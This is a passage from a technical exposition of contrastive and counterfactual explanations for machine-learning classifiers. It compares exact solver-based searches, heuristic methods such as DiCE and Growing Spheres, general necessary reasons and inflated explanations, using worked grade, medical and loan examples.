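The two grades become equal only when the program fixes *R*, so it frees *R* again and returns {R}. Testing each feature takes two runs of the model, whether the model is a formula, a forest or a neural network.

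The witness here has a project mark of 10, which is as extreme as possible, so the program uses binary search to reduce it. Since 8 gives a B and 10 gives an A, the program tries 9, which gives an A, then 8.5 and 8.75, which give a B, and so on towards 9. For the quiz, the search range starts as 5 to 10 and shrinks below 0.01 after nine runs.

Binary search works less well for two or more features because the result can depend on the order in which the program searches them. For the student with 9 in the exam, 5 in both the quiz and the homework, and no way to improve the project, one CXp for an A is {Q, X}, with both marks at 10 as the witness. If the program lowers the quiz mark as far as it can and then the exam mark, it stops at 8.33 in the quiz and 10 in the exam, a total rise of 4.33. If it starts with the exam, it stops at 10 in the quiz and 9.17 in the exam, a total rise of 5.17.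 In both cases it can't lower either mark any further on its own, but only the first result is the smallest L1 change.

The two extremes are also not always enough to show that a foil in the middle of the scale is possible. If *L* gets a D and *U* gets a B, some models could still jump from B to D without ever giving a C. The test does not work for blood types, which have no lowest or highest value.

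### Decision trees

In a decision tree, each leaf covers a box of inputs, with a range or a set of values for each feature. To reach a leaf, we have to change exactly the features whose current values lie outside its box. A program can list these features for each leaf that gives another class, then keep the lists that contain no other list. These are the CXps. A tree has at most as many CXps as leaves, which allowed Huang and colleagues to prove that a program can list them all in polynomial time.

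The same pass can find the nearest case. For each leaf, the program moves every feature that lies outside the box to the closest permitted value and calculates the distance from the original case. It then picks the leaf with the smallest distance. This works for any distance measure that adds up a separate term for each feature.

The nearest case may differ from the original input in features that no CXp contains. In the earlier loan example, the model requires an income of \$40,000, or \$30,000 with a repaid loan, and the applicant earns \$20,000 and has never repaid a loan.

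| Leaf that approves the loan | Features to change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| At least \$40,000 | Income | \$20,000 more |
| At least \$30,000 but less than \$40,000, with a repaid loan | Income and repaid loan | \$10,000 more, and a repaid loan |

The only CXp is {income}, because changing income alone can reverse the decision. But if repaying a small loan is easier for this applicant than earning another \$10,000, the second leaf is closer, and a list of CXps would not include it.

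### Forests and boosted trees

In a forest, a case reaches one leaf in every tree. With 100 trees of 20 leaves each, there are 20¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, although most require contradictory feature values. A program can describe the forest as a set of constraints and pass them to a solver instead of listing the combinations.

For each threshold $t_{jk}$ of feature *j*, let $z_{jk}$ be true if $x_j \leq t_{jk}$. For each leaf $\ell$, let $y_\ell$ be true if the case reaches that leaf. The constraints are:

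- If $x_j$ is at or below one threshold, it is also at or below every higher one, so $z_{jk} \rightarrow z_{j,k+1}$.
- The case reaches exactly one leaf in each tree.
- If $y_\ell$ is true, so are all the conditions on the path to leaf $\ell$.
- The votes of the chosen leaves add up to the foil.

A SAT solver determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies constraints like these. For each test in the deletion procedure, the program adds constraints that keep each fixed feature in its present interval. If the solver finds no solution, this proves that the remaining features cannot change the class.

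A MaxSAT solver also accepts *soft* constraints, which it may break, and it minimizes the total weight of those it breaks. If each feature has a soft constraint of weight 1 for staying unchanged, an optimal solution gives a smallest CXp. The total weight can represent distance instead if there is one soft constraint for each threshold. For an income of \$20,000 and thresholds at \$30,000 and \$40,000, crossing each threshold adds 10,000, so the total equals the L1 distance to the last threshold crossed.

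Boosted trees add up numerical scores instead of counting votes. This suits *mixed-integer programming*, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers. Each $y_\ell$ becomes 0 or 1, and the model's score is $\sum_\ell s_\ell\, y_\ell$, where $s_\ell$ is the score at leaf $\ell$. Categorical features follow the one-hot rule given earlier.

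If a mixed-integer solver runs out of time, it still provides the best case found so far and a lower bound on the objective value of any case. If the best case has a value of 3.4 and the bound is 3.1, that value is at most 10% above the true minimum.

### ReLU networks

Many neural networks are made of *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The grading model is a very small network of this kind, because its score can be written with one such unit:

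$$S = R + \max(0, a), \qquad a = 0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H - R$$

The maximum is not linear, but a switch *d* that is either 0 or 1 turns it into linear constraints. Since *a* always lies between −10 and 10, we can write *y* for the unit's output and require

$$y \geq 0, \quad y \geq a, \quad y \leq 10d, \quad y \leq a + 10(1 - d)$$

These constraints force *y* to equal *a* when *d* = 1 and 0 when *d* = 0. The solver then minimises the cost, subject to the requirement for an A that *R* + *y* be at least 9.

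With *d* = 0, the score equals the project mark, and the smallest L1 change is 1. With *d* = 1, the score equals the weighted sum, and the smallest L1 change is 3.33. The solver picks the smaller change and returns a project mark of 9. The switch *d* has a clear meaning here because it determines which of the two routes to an A the student takes.

A network with 50 units has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) switch settings, but the solver can usually avoid trying them all. It first relaxes the switches, letting them take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound on the objective. If the bound for a group of settings is higher than the objective value of a case it has already found, it can discard the whole group. This works best when the limits on *a* are tight. Limits of −1,000 and 1,000 would also be correct for the grading model, but they would give much weaker bounds.

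Solvers allow small numerical errors, so a solver may accept a project mark of 8.9999995 as 9 when the model still gives it a B. A program should therefore run the model on the changed case before showing that case to anyone. Smooth units such as the sigmoid have no exact description of this kind, so any guarantee applies only to an approximation of the network.

### Nearest-neighbour models

A nearest-neighbour model gives a case the class of the closest record in its training data. With straight-line distance, a case **x** is at least as close to record **p** as to record **q** if

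$$2(\mathbf{q} - \mathbf{p}) \cdot \mathbf{x} \leq \|\mathbf{q}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{p}\|^2$$

This inequality is linear in **x**. For each record **p** whose class is the foil, the program can constrain **x** to be closer to **p** than to any record of another class, and find the smallest change that meets those constraints. The smallest of these changes gives the nearest case. This takes one fairly easy optimisation per such record.

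Suppose such a model uses only quiz and project marks, and its data are a B student with (5, 7) and an A student with (9, 9). A new student with (5, 8) gets a B. The inequality reduces to 2*Q* + *R* ≥ 22, and the left side is 18 for this student. Under L1, the smallest change is to raise the quiz mark by 2. Under L2, it is to raise the quiz mark by 1.6 and the project mark by 0.8. Either change leaves the student equally close to both records, so the marks must rise slightly more unless ties count as an A. A program could also return the A student's record, which certainly describes a possible student but is at an L1 distance of 5 from the new student.

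Many nearest-neighbour models take a vote among the closest *k* records. The program then has to check groups of records that could win the vote, and the number of groups grows quickly with *k*.

### How hard the exact search is

If only one categorical feature may change, we can try all its values. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, use this to test whether a feature belongs to every AXp, which is the same as testing whether it is a CXp by itself. The test takes one run of the model per value, or three runs for Susan's blood type, even if the model is a large neural network.

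They call the result "useless" for numerical features, which have infinitely many values. A tree with *m* thresholds for a feature needs only *m* + 1 runs, one for each interval. They also give a faster method that tests all of a tree's features in time proportional to the tree's size. A deep ReLU network has no such short list of thresholds. A single real number can store a long list of yes-or-no values in its digits, and successive layers can extract them one by one. Deciding whether a change to that one number can alter the output may then be as hard as deciding whether changes to the whole list can.

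When several features may change, the number of combinations multiplies. There were six ways to change both Susan's weight and her blood type, but there are about 3.5 billion ways to change all ten features of a case when each has ten values. For finite categories, Bertossi searches the combinations with a general-purpose solver for logic programs. Each solution of the program describes one changed case, and the solver can return every case or only those with the fewest changes. The program can contain the classifier as a set of rules or call it as a black box. A user can also ask, for example, whether income changes in all of the explanations with the fewest changes.

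Whether features are continuous can matter even for a linear model. Suppose an applicant needs 10 more points and has three possible changes.

| Change | Points | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 5 |

If the applicant can make part of a change, the best plan is to start with the change that gives the most points per unit of cost. All of A and a tenth of B gives 10 points at a cost of 9. If each change is all or nothing, starting with A leads to a total cost of at least 13, whereas B alone costs 10. Choosing the lowest-cost set of all-or-nothing changes is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If only the number of changes counts, the linear case is easy again, because the program can take the changes with the most points first.

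*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises earlier results for other models. Finding a smallest CXp takes polynomial time for a decision tree but is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. Finding a smallest AXp is NP-hard even for a single decision tree. The solvers described above therefore offer no guarantee about how long they take, despite their other guarantees.

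Their own results concern a probabilistic version of contrastive explanations, in which a set of features qualifies if changing those features at random alters the outcome with probability at least $\delta$. Suppose every quiz mark from 0 to 10 is equally likely. Then varying {Q} alone gives the student an A with probability 1/6, or about 17%. If the exam mark also varies at random, the probability falls to 0.7%, because most exam marks are lower than the student's 10. Adding a feature to a qualifying set can therefore disqualify it, so the argument that one pass of the deletion procedure is enough no longer holds.

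For this version, Bassan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a minimal set for a neural network or a tree ensemble, unless P = NP. Under the same assumption, no such algorithm can guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the smallest size, even if the data contain only one record. Neither theorem applies to ordinary CXps.

### Searching without a description of the model

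The best-known heuristic method is that of Wachter and colleagues. It uses the model's numerical output *f*, such as a score or probability, and a target value *y* for the foil. It looks for the case **x** that minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(\mathbf{x}) - y)^2 + d(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{v})$$

where *d* is the distance from the instance **v**. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much missing the target matters compared with moving further from the instance. The program minimises the sum by taking small steps downhill, then increases $\lambda$ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

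For the student with the B, suppose that only the project mark may change and the target score is 9. Under L1, the minimum is at $R = 9 - 1/(2\lambda)$, which is 8.5 for $\lambda$ = 1, 8.95 for $\lambda$ = 10 and 8.995 for $\lambda$ = 100. The search stops below 9 however large $\lambda$ is, so the student still gets a B. With a target of 9.1, any $\lambda$ of at least 5 gives an A.

If all four marks can change, the search may also take the wrong route. The student's weighted sum and project mark are both 8, so raising either would raise the score. Suppose the first step raises the quiz mark. The weighted sum is then the larger of the two, and a small rise in the project mark no longer has any effect. The search continues with the quiz and settles near 25/3, at a cost of 3.33, without finding the project mark that costs 1. (This assumes that the search keeps the exam mark at 10 or below.)

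*Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) reports that the method often failed to find any valid case on the power dataset, one of the paper's two datasets, and attributes these failures to this kind of local minimum.

Growing Spheres (Laugel et al., 2017) searches by random sampling, so it does not need the model's gradients. It samples points in a ball around the instance and halves the radius until none of the sampled points gets the foil. It then samples from thin shells, each further out than the last, until at least one point does. It takes the closest such point and resets the changed features to their original values, starting with the smallest change, for as long as the class remains the foil.

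Resetting resembles the deletion procedure but guarantees less. Suppose the search finds the marks (8, 10, 6, 8), with a weighted sum of exactly 9. Resetting homework to 5 lowers the sum to 8.9 and loses the A, so the program keeps both changes. The deletion procedure would have fixed homework at 5 and let the quiz mark rise a little further.

Random sampling also becomes inefficient as the number of features grows. If we ignore the limits on the marks, about one in 60 random directions leads to a project mark of at least 9 at a distance of 1.1 from the student with the B. Adding 16 features that have no effect on the grade reduces that share to about 6 in a billion. The program will then almost certainly miss the nearby cases and return one from a shell further out.

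DiCE, by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), searches for *k* cases together, so that the user has a choice. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \text{loss}(f(\mathbf{c}_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i} d(\mathbf{c}_i, \mathbf{v}) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(\mathbf{c}_i, \mathbf{c}_j)}$$

The first term penalises cases that do not get the foil, and the second penalises distance. The determinant rewards variety, since it is 0 for two identical cases and close to 1 for two very different ones. Under L1 distance, it is only 0.56 for two cases with project marks of 9 and 9.5, but 0.96 for one case with a project mark of 9 and another with a quiz mark of 25/3. DiCE then reduces the number of changed features in a separate final step.

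Categorical features are difficult for all three methods. A small step along the slope could turn a patient's blood type into 0.7 of type A and 0.3 of type O. DiCE adds a penalty that makes the columns for a category sum to 1, then selects the value with the largest share, but this rounding can undo the change of class. A program can instead run a separate search for each combination of categories. This keeps the categories exact but soon becomes slow. In the comparison by El Zini and colleagues, all three methods handle only two-valued categories.

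### Exact and heuristic searches compared

| | Exact search | Heuristic search |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case get the foil? | Yes, apart from rounding errors | Only if the program checks the final case |
| Is it the nearest? | Yes, or within a known margin | Unknown |
| What if the search finds nothing? | Once the search is complete, no case exists | A case may still exist |
| Categories and whole numbers | Part of the constraints | Often need rounding or separate runs |
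| Access to the model | Usually its full structure | Its outputs, and sometimes its slopes |
| Running time | Can grow exponentially | The user can limit it |

A lender needs an exact search before telling an applicant that no change would have reversed a refusal, because a heuristic search can miss a change that exists. A heuristic search may well be good enough for a quick suggestion, as long as the program runs the model on the result to check that the outcome changes.

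Recent benchmarks mostly compare heuristic methods. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods on 18 datasets, several of which have both categorical and numerical features. None of the methods used SAT or mixed-integer search. The best method depended on the measure. CADEX found the closest cases but reached the foil only moderately often on mixed data. DiCE changed the fewest features. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which learn what realistic records look like, reached the foil almost every time. Among the methods that explain single predictions, running times ranged from under a second for the method of Wachter and colleagues to more than 470 seconds for CEGP.

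They also tested models that predict a number, aiming to raise the prediction by 20% of its range. The method of Wachter and colleagues did best overall, but its average error was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is half the intended rise.

A benchmark's averages can favour methods that fail often. *FlowCF* (2026) averages distance only over the cases that reach the foil. Suppose one prediction needs a change of 1 and another needs a change of 5. A method that solves both has an average distance of 3, while a method that solves only the easy one has an average of 1 and looks better. A fairer comparison would use only the predictions that every method solved. *FlowCF* does helpfully report changes to categories and changes to numbers separately. A single count would be the same for a method that changes someone's occupation and marital status as for one that slightly adjusts two amounts.

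Validity scores may not be comparable either. *PAR* (2026) learns in advance how to generate cases, so each new one takes very little time, but the cases are somewhat farther from the original and change more features. It divides features into intervals and tests its own cases with a classifier that works on those intervals, but tests the other methods' cases with a classifier that uses the original values. A case can therefore count as valid for *PAR* without being tested on the classifier that uses the original values.

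None of these measures shows how far a returned case is from the true minimum. For small models, an exact solver could compute that minimum for each prediction.

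## Giving each changed feature a range of values

A single changed case, such as a quiz mark of 10 for the student with the B, does not show which other marks would also have changed the grade. A range can show this, but only if the reader knows whether "a quiz mark from 6.67 to 10" means that every mark in the range changes the grade or that at least one does. Two papers from 2023 attach sets of values to an explanation, one using the first meaning and the other using the second.

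### Every way out changes the outcome

Ji and Darwiche call their version a *general necessary reason* (GNR). It names a set of features $\beta$ and gives each feature *j* in it a set of values $N_j$, which contains the present value $v_j$ but not the whole domain. If every named feature leaves its set and all the other features stay as they are, the class changes:

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin \beta} (x_i = v_i) \wedge \bigwedge_{j \in \beta} (x_j \notin N_j)\Big] \rightarrow (\kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c)$$

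A CXp requires only that one such input exists. A GNR must meet two further conditions. First, removing any value from any $N_j$ must make the statement false, so the sets exclude as many successful changes as possible. Second, no proper subset of $\beta$ can make the statement true with any choice of sets, a condition called *variable-minimality*.

Ji and Darwiche write the reason as a clause $\sigma$, which is an "or" statement such as "the weight is over or the blood type is A". If $\mathcal{I}$ is the instance and $\Delta$ is a formula true of exactly the inputs in its class, the main condition is

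$$(\mathcal{I} \setminus\!\setminus \sigma) \wedge \neg\sigma \models \neg\Delta$$

where $\mathcal{I} \setminus\!\setminus \sigma$ means the instance's values for the features that $\sigma$ leaves out. For a CXp, the left side only has to be compatible with $\neg\Delta$.

The student with marks (*Q*, *X*, *H*, *R*) = (5, 10, 5, 8) has two GNRs: "the quiz mark is below 25/3" and "the project mark is below 9". Ji and Darwiche assume that each feature has finitely many values, but the condition also makes sense for real numbers. Both GNRs describe marks that *keep* the B, so advice to the student should give the remaining marks: any quiz mark from 25/3 to 10, or any project mark from 9 to 10.

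A GNR can also replace a long list of explanations. In the earlier example of ten features that are all red, a program with one-hot columns found 1,024 minimal explanations. There is only one GNR, "at least one feature is red", and leaving it requires changing every red feature to another color.

### Susan's reasons under the two models

Susan is 55 or over and overweight, and she has blood type A. Under both models, she has the CXps {age} and {weight, blood type}. The first model's judgment reverses if her weight and blood type change to underweight with type O, normal weight with type AB, or normal weight with type O.

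The changes outside a GNR always form a grid, in which any of the new weights can go with any of the new blood types. The three changes above do not form a grid, because underweight with type AB fails. Covering them requires two overlapping grids, so the first model has two GNRs for the same pair of features.

| Model | General necessary reason | Changes that leave it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Weight is over, or type is A, B or AB | Under or normal, with O |
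| First | Weight is under or over, or type is A or B | Normal, with AB or O |
| Second | Weight is normal or over, or type is A or O | Under, with B or AB |

Both models also have the GNR "the age is 55 or over". The explanations now differ between the models, as they should.

The judgment can change even when the input stays within one GNR. Normal weight with type AB satisfies the first row, because AB is on its list, but it falls outside the second row and reverses the judgment, so a reader needs both rows. A GNR with a single feature avoids this problem because its set contains exactly the values that keep the present class while the other features are fixed.

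Deleting the values from a GNR and keeping the feature names always gives a CXp. Ji and Darwiche prove that every CXp can be obtained this way, so a user who switches from CXps to GNRs loses none of the feature sets.

### Why no feature may be unnecessary

One possible statement about the student with the B is "The quiz mark is at least 5/3 and below 25/3, or the project mark is at least 7 and below 9." A student whose marks leave both ranges always gets a different grade. The grade is a C if both marks fall below their ranges, and an A if either rises above its range. Neither range could be narrower. But someone who follows the statement has to change both marks, even though raising one would be enough. Variable-minimality rules out the statement because the quiz and the project each have their own GNR.

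This also removes the only mention of a lower grade. For "why not a C?", we can again follow Darwiche and Ji and explain the decision "not a C". The ranges that lead to a C are then:

- *Q* below 5/3 and *R* below 7;
- *X* at least 5 and below 25/3, and *R* below 7;
- *X* below 25/3, and *R* at least 5 and below 7.

The exam and project need two entries for the same reason that Susan's weight and blood type do. A single grid with *X* below 25/3 and *R* below 7 would include students with both marks below 5, who get a D or worse.

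### The general reason

To find GNRs without trying every combination of values, Ji and Darwiche first build a formula they call the *general reason*. They use a *selection operator*, which for a value *x* of feature *X* is

$$\overline{\forall} x \cdot \Delta = \Delta \wedge (\Delta | x)$$

Here $\Delta | x$ is the formula $\Delta$ with *X* set to *x*. An input satisfies the resulting formula if it belongs to the class and would still belong to it with *X* reset to *x*. Applying the operator once for each of the instance's values gives the general reason. An input satisfies the general reason if it stays in the class no matter which of its values we reset to the instance's.

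The older *complete reason*, from which Darwiche and Ji obtain CXps, is stricter. An input satisfies it only if the class stays the same when the features that differ from the instance take *any* values. A patient of 55 or over can have 12 combinations of weight and blood type. The same six, those with an overweight patient or type A, satisfy the complete reason for both of Susan's models. Nine satisfy the general reason for the first model and ten for the second, so the general reason distinguishes the models.

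Applying the operator to an arbitrary formula may double its length for each feature. For decision trees and decision graphs (trees whose branches may rejoin), Ji and Darwiche give a closed form that needs only one pass. Let a node *T* test feature *X*, and let branch *j* lead to node $T_j$ for values in the set $S_j$. Then

$$\Gamma[T] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } T \text{ is a leaf with class } c \\ \text{false} & \text{if } T \text{ is a leaf with another class} \\ \bigwedge_j \big(\Gamma[T_j] \vee \ell_j\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

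where $\ell_j$ is the statement $X \notin S_j$ if the instance's value lies outside $S_j$, and false if it lies inside.

Take the loan model that requires an income of \$40,000, or \$30,000 with a repaid loan. An applicant with \$20,000 and no repaid loan gets a refusal. Suppose the tree first tests for \$40,000, then for \$30,000, then for a repaid loan. The branch for \$40,000 or more leads to approval, so to stay refused, the applicant's income must avoid it. The branch from \$30,000 up to \$40,000 leads to refusal only without a repaid loan. The general reason for the refusal is therefore

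- the income is below \$40,000, **and**
- the income is outside the range from \$30,000 up to \$40,000, or there is no repaid loan.

### Combining clauses by resolution

The GNRs are the strongest clauses that follow from the general reason, leaving out any that are not variable-minimal. To find them, a program first writes the general reason as a list of clauses that must all hold. It then applies a version of *resolution*, a standard rule of inference, adapted to features with many values:

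$$(X \in A) \vee \sigma_1 \quad \text{and} \quad (X \in B) \vee \sigma_2 \quad \text{give} \quad (X \in A \cap B) \vee \sigma_1 \vee \sigma_2$$

If neither $\sigma_1$ nor $\sigma_2$ holds, *X* must be in both *A* and *B*, so the new clause follows. The program skips pairs in which one set contains the other, since these yield nothing new. It repeats the step until no new clauses appear, dropping any clause that is weaker than another.

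We can derive Susan's reasons by starting with one clause for each change that reverses the judgment and resolving these clauses with each other. For the first model, two of the clauses are "the weight is not under, or the type is not O" and "the weight is not normal, or the type is not O". Only "over" is both not under and not normal, so resolving them on weight gives "the weight is over, or the type is not O", which is the first row of the table. Resolving the two clauses for normal weight on blood type gives the second row.

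In the loan example, resolution on income gives "the income is below \$30,000, or there is no repaid loan". This is true, and it is useful because it shows that an income of \$30,000 and a repaid loan would be enough for approval. But the program discards it because it mentions two features, while "the income is below \$40,000" mentions only one of them. The only GNR for this applicant points to an income of \$40,000, so a list of GNRs, like a list of CXps, leaves out the other route to approval.

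Keeping such clauses would be risky, as Ji and Darwiche show with an artificial model. It has three features with three values each, and its decision is reversed by nine changes, each involving exactly two features. Resolution nevertheless derives the clause "at least one of the three features keeps its present value". Violating this clause requires changing all three features, and no such change reverses the decision. Variable-minimal clauses never have this fault. A program that shows the user larger clauses would have to test each one against the model first.

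Variable-minimality also saves work, because Ji and Darwiche prove that the program can discard larger clauses after every resolution step without losing a GNR. For a decision tree, the starting list has no more clauses than the general reason has nodes, but resolution can still produce many more before it finishes. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Thresholds that do not matter on their own

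Ji and Darwiche apply the same ideas to a decision tree that uses age and body mass index (BMI). The tree splits age at 18 and 40, and BMI at 25, 27 and 30. The person is 42 with a BMI of 28, and the decision is "yes".

If a program replaces each number with its interval, this person is described as "40 or over" with a BMI "from 27 to below 30". Each of the two features is a CXp on its own, so one CXp amounts to "the BMI is from 27 to below 30". A BMI of 32 would not change the decision, though a reader might conclude from this CXp that it would. The interval ends at 30 only because the tree tests that value somewhere.

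The GNRs are "the age is at least 18" and "the BMI is at least 25". The decision changes if the BMI falls below 25 at the same age, or if the age falls below 18 at the same BMI. The thresholds at 27, 30 and 40 disappear because crossing any one of them alone does not change the decision for this person.

Sufficient reasons improve in the same way. The only AXp contains both features, and with these intervals it repeats the description of the person. Allowing wider sets of values for the features gives two *general sufficient reasons*, each of which guarantees a "yes" for everyone it covers: "at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27" and "at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25".

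### Widening an AXp

Izza and colleagues reach similar sufficient reasons by a different route. They take an AXp $\alpha$ and replace the present value of each of its features with a set $\mathbb{E}_j$ that contains that value:

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{j \in \alpha} (x_j \in \mathbb{E}_j)\Big] \rightarrow (\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c)$$

Each set must be as large as possible, meaning that adding any other value to it would break the guarantee. The result is an *inflated AXp*. If all features have finitely many values, the inflated AXps are the same as the general sufficient reasons.

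The program widens the set of values for one feature at a time. For a categorical feature, it tries adding each other value and keeps those that leave the formula true. For an ordinal or continuous feature, it first tests whether the range can extend to the end of the domain. If not, it moves the upper limit outwards in steps of a chosen size until the formula is false, then goes back one step. It then does the same for the lower limit. Binary search can replace the fixed steps.

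One of their examples is a model of accident risk. Adults are always low risk, while other drivers are high risk if their car is red, blue, green or black. For a young driver with a red car, the program can add "senior" to the age groups but not "adult". It then adds blue, green and black to the car colours. The inflated AXp is that the driver is young or senior and the car is one of those four colours.

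For the student with the B, the AXp is {Q, R}. The exam and homework marks can take any values, so the weighted sum can be as high as 0.3*Q* + 7 and as low as 0.3*Q*. To rule out an A, *Q* must be below 20/3 and *R* below 9. To rule out a C, *R* must be at least 7, because the weighted sum might be too low to help. The inflated AXp is therefore

$$Q \in [0, 20/3), \qquad R \in [7, 9)$$

The paper's examples are inconsistent about this case. In one, the student's project mark is 7 instead of 8, though the ranges are the same. Another includes the exam mark in the AXp, where it is unnecessary. In a third, the quiz range starts at 3.4, but any quiz mark is high enough if the project mark is at least 7.

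The order of widening doesn't matter for this student, but it does for the person with a BMI of 28. Widening age first gives "at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27", and widening BMI first gives "at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25".

### Inflated CXps promise only that some value works

Izza and colleagues give two definitions of an inflated CXp. The first widens the features *outside* the CXp, which would otherwise stay fixed:

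$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{j \notin \beta} (x_j \in \mathbb{E}_j)\Big] \wedge (\kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c)$$

They acknowledge that this says less than an ordinary CXp. With the project range above, the explanation {Q} means only that *some* student with a project mark from 7 to below 9 gets a grade other than B. That student's exam and homework marks may differ from those of the student who asked for the explanation. Wider sets of values make such an input easier to find, so the formula does not limit how wide they can be. The formula's advantage is that the feature sets are the same as before, so the hitting-set relation between AXps and CXps still holds.

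The second definition keeps the other features fixed and gives each feature in the CXp a set of new values $\mathbb{G}_j$:

$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{j \notin \beta} (x_j = v_j) \wedge \bigwedge_{j \in \beta} (x_j \in \mathbb{G}_j)\Big] \wedge (\kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c)$$

This looks much more like a GNR, with $\mathbb{G}_j$ as the values outside $N_j$. But it still begins with "there exists", so a single successful combination of values from the sets satisfies it.

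The sets come from an extended form of duality. The program picks one feature from each inflated AXp so that the chosen features form a minimal hitting set. For each chosen feature *j*, $\mathbb{G}_j$ contains the values that lie outside $\mathbb{E}_j$ in every inflated AXp from which the program picked *j*. The student with the B has only one inflated AXp. Picking the quiz gives quiz marks from 20/3 to 10, and picking the project gives project marks below 7 and from 9 to 10.

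Many of these marks leave the grade at B. A quiz mark of 7 brings the weighted sum only to 8.6. Lowering the project mark alone has no effect, because the weighted sum is already 8. The three kinds of explanation compare as follows.

| Explanation | Quiz alone | Project alone |
|---|---|---|
| CXp | Some mark from 0 to 10 changes the grade | Some mark from 0 to 10 changes the grade |
| Inflated CXp, by duality | Some mark from 6.67 to 10 does | Some mark below 7 or from 9 to 10 does |
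| GNR | Every mark from 8.33 to 10 does | Every mark from 9 to 10 does |

Half of the inflated quiz range and seven eighths of the inflated project range would not change this student's grade, because an AXp has to hold for any exam and homework marks. A quiz mark of 20/3 no longer *guarantees* a B, since a student with full marks in the exam and homework would get an A. But this student has 5 for homework and still gets a B at 20/3.

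Duality sometimes gives the exact answer, as it does for the second of Susan's two models. For the first model, it combines underweight or normal weight with type AB or O. Three of those four combinations reverse the judgment, but underweight with type AB does not. For the second model, it combines underweight with type B or AB. Both combinations reverse the judgment, so the result agrees with the GNR.

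Izza and colleagues also state the duality as a general rule that every inflated AXp and every inflated CXp must have a feature whose two sets, $\mathbb{E}_j$ and $\mathbb{G}_j$, share no values. The second definition is too loose to ensure this. It accepts "any quiz mark except 5" for $\mathbb{G}_Q$ because a mark of 10 gives an A, but that set overlaps the range from 0 to 20/3. Their proof takes a value from the overlap and assumes that it changes the class. This would be valid if every combination of values in the sets changed the class, but the definition requires only one to do so.

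They suggest computing each set by starting with the whole domain and removing values for as long as the formula stays true. This could continue until only a quiz mark of 10 was left, which is just an ordinary witness.

The sets from duality can still save this student time, because they contain every quiz or project mark that would change the grade on its own, and a program needs to test only the marks in them. Some of those marks may not change the grade, so a student who reads the sets as advice may work for a quiz mark of 7 and get another B.

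### Growing a range from a witness

The widening procedure of Izza and colleagues can produce the stronger kind of range if we start it from a witness. We keep the features outside the CXp at their present values and widen the ranges of the changed features as long as *no* combination of values in those ranges gets the original class. For the student with the B, the procedure starts from a quiz mark of 10, moves down in steps of 0.2, and stops at 8.4 because 8.2 gives a weighted sum of 8.96. If all features have finitely many values and the procedure tries them all, the values it leaves out form a GNR.

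With continuous features, widening outwards from one value finds a single unbroken range, which may miss other values that work. Suppose the student had not done the project and had marks of (5, 10, 5, 0), which would still give a B. The GNR for the quiz would be "at least 5/3 and below 25/3", with a C for quiz marks below that range and an A for marks above it. If the program starts from 10, it finds only the upper range. That is probably what the student wants, and choosing A as the foil would also exclude the lower range from the GNR.

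For a forest, each widening step requires a call to a SAT solver, and the 2023 experiments of Izza and colleagues suggest that this is practical. They trained forests of 100 trees on 38 datasets and computed inflated AXps on a laptop, which took 7.11 seconds on average. One dataset, which averaged 144 seconds, accounts for more than half of the total, and half of the datasets took less than half a second. They did not test inflated CXps or ranges grown from a witness. Growing ranges from a witness should need similar solver calls, but with fewer free features.

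They measured success by the number of values or intervals that the program added to each set. The averages range from 0 to about 832. These numbers depend partly on how many thresholds the forest contains, and a hundred intervals between closely spaced thresholds may cover only a small part of the domain. The program added nothing on three datasets because all their features are yes-or-no. A yes-or-no feature in an AXp can't gain its other value, because its set would then be its whole domain and the feature would be unnecessary.

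Later work has also focused mostly on sufficient reasons. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) replaces the step-by-step widening with a sequence of optimisation problems that find the limits of each range, and presents this as more efficient. The same idea would suit ranges grown from a witness, because the limit of a range is the nearest value where the original class returns.

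### When ranges do not fit the boundary

Separate ranges describe a sloping boundary badly. The earlier student has 9 in the exam, 5 in the quiz and homework, and no way to improve the project. An A requires $0.3Q + 0.6X \geq 8.5$. A quiz mark of at least 9 with an exam mark of at least 9.67 is enough, and so is a quiz mark of at least 9.5 with an exam mark of at least 9.42. Infinitely many such pairs exist, and each gives a different GNR for the foil A. If the teacher marks in whole numbers, the only remaining pair is at least 9 in the quiz and 10 in the exam.

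The contrastive constraints in *ReasonX* avoid this problem because they keep the inequality. Each rule about the decision tree comes with an estimate of its fidelity. This estimate matters if the tree only approximates the model that made the decision, because every solution works for the tree but some may not work for the model.

For neural networks, *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) compares intervals with more general regions. Widening the intervals in a fixed order favours some directions over others, and the program could not always widen the interval for every feature, but the intervals gave simpler formulas. A student would probably find a single pair such as "at least 9 in the quiz and at least 9.67 in the exam" easier to use than the inequality, even though it leaves out other pairs that would have worked.

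## Stating which other features must stay as they are

The student with marks (*Q*, *X*, *H*, *R*) = (5, 10, 5, 8) could get an A by raising the quiz mark to 25/3, but would lose it if the homework mark fell. CXps and general necessary reasons hold every unnamed feature at its current value, so the student would not learn from either that the homework mark in particular must not fall.

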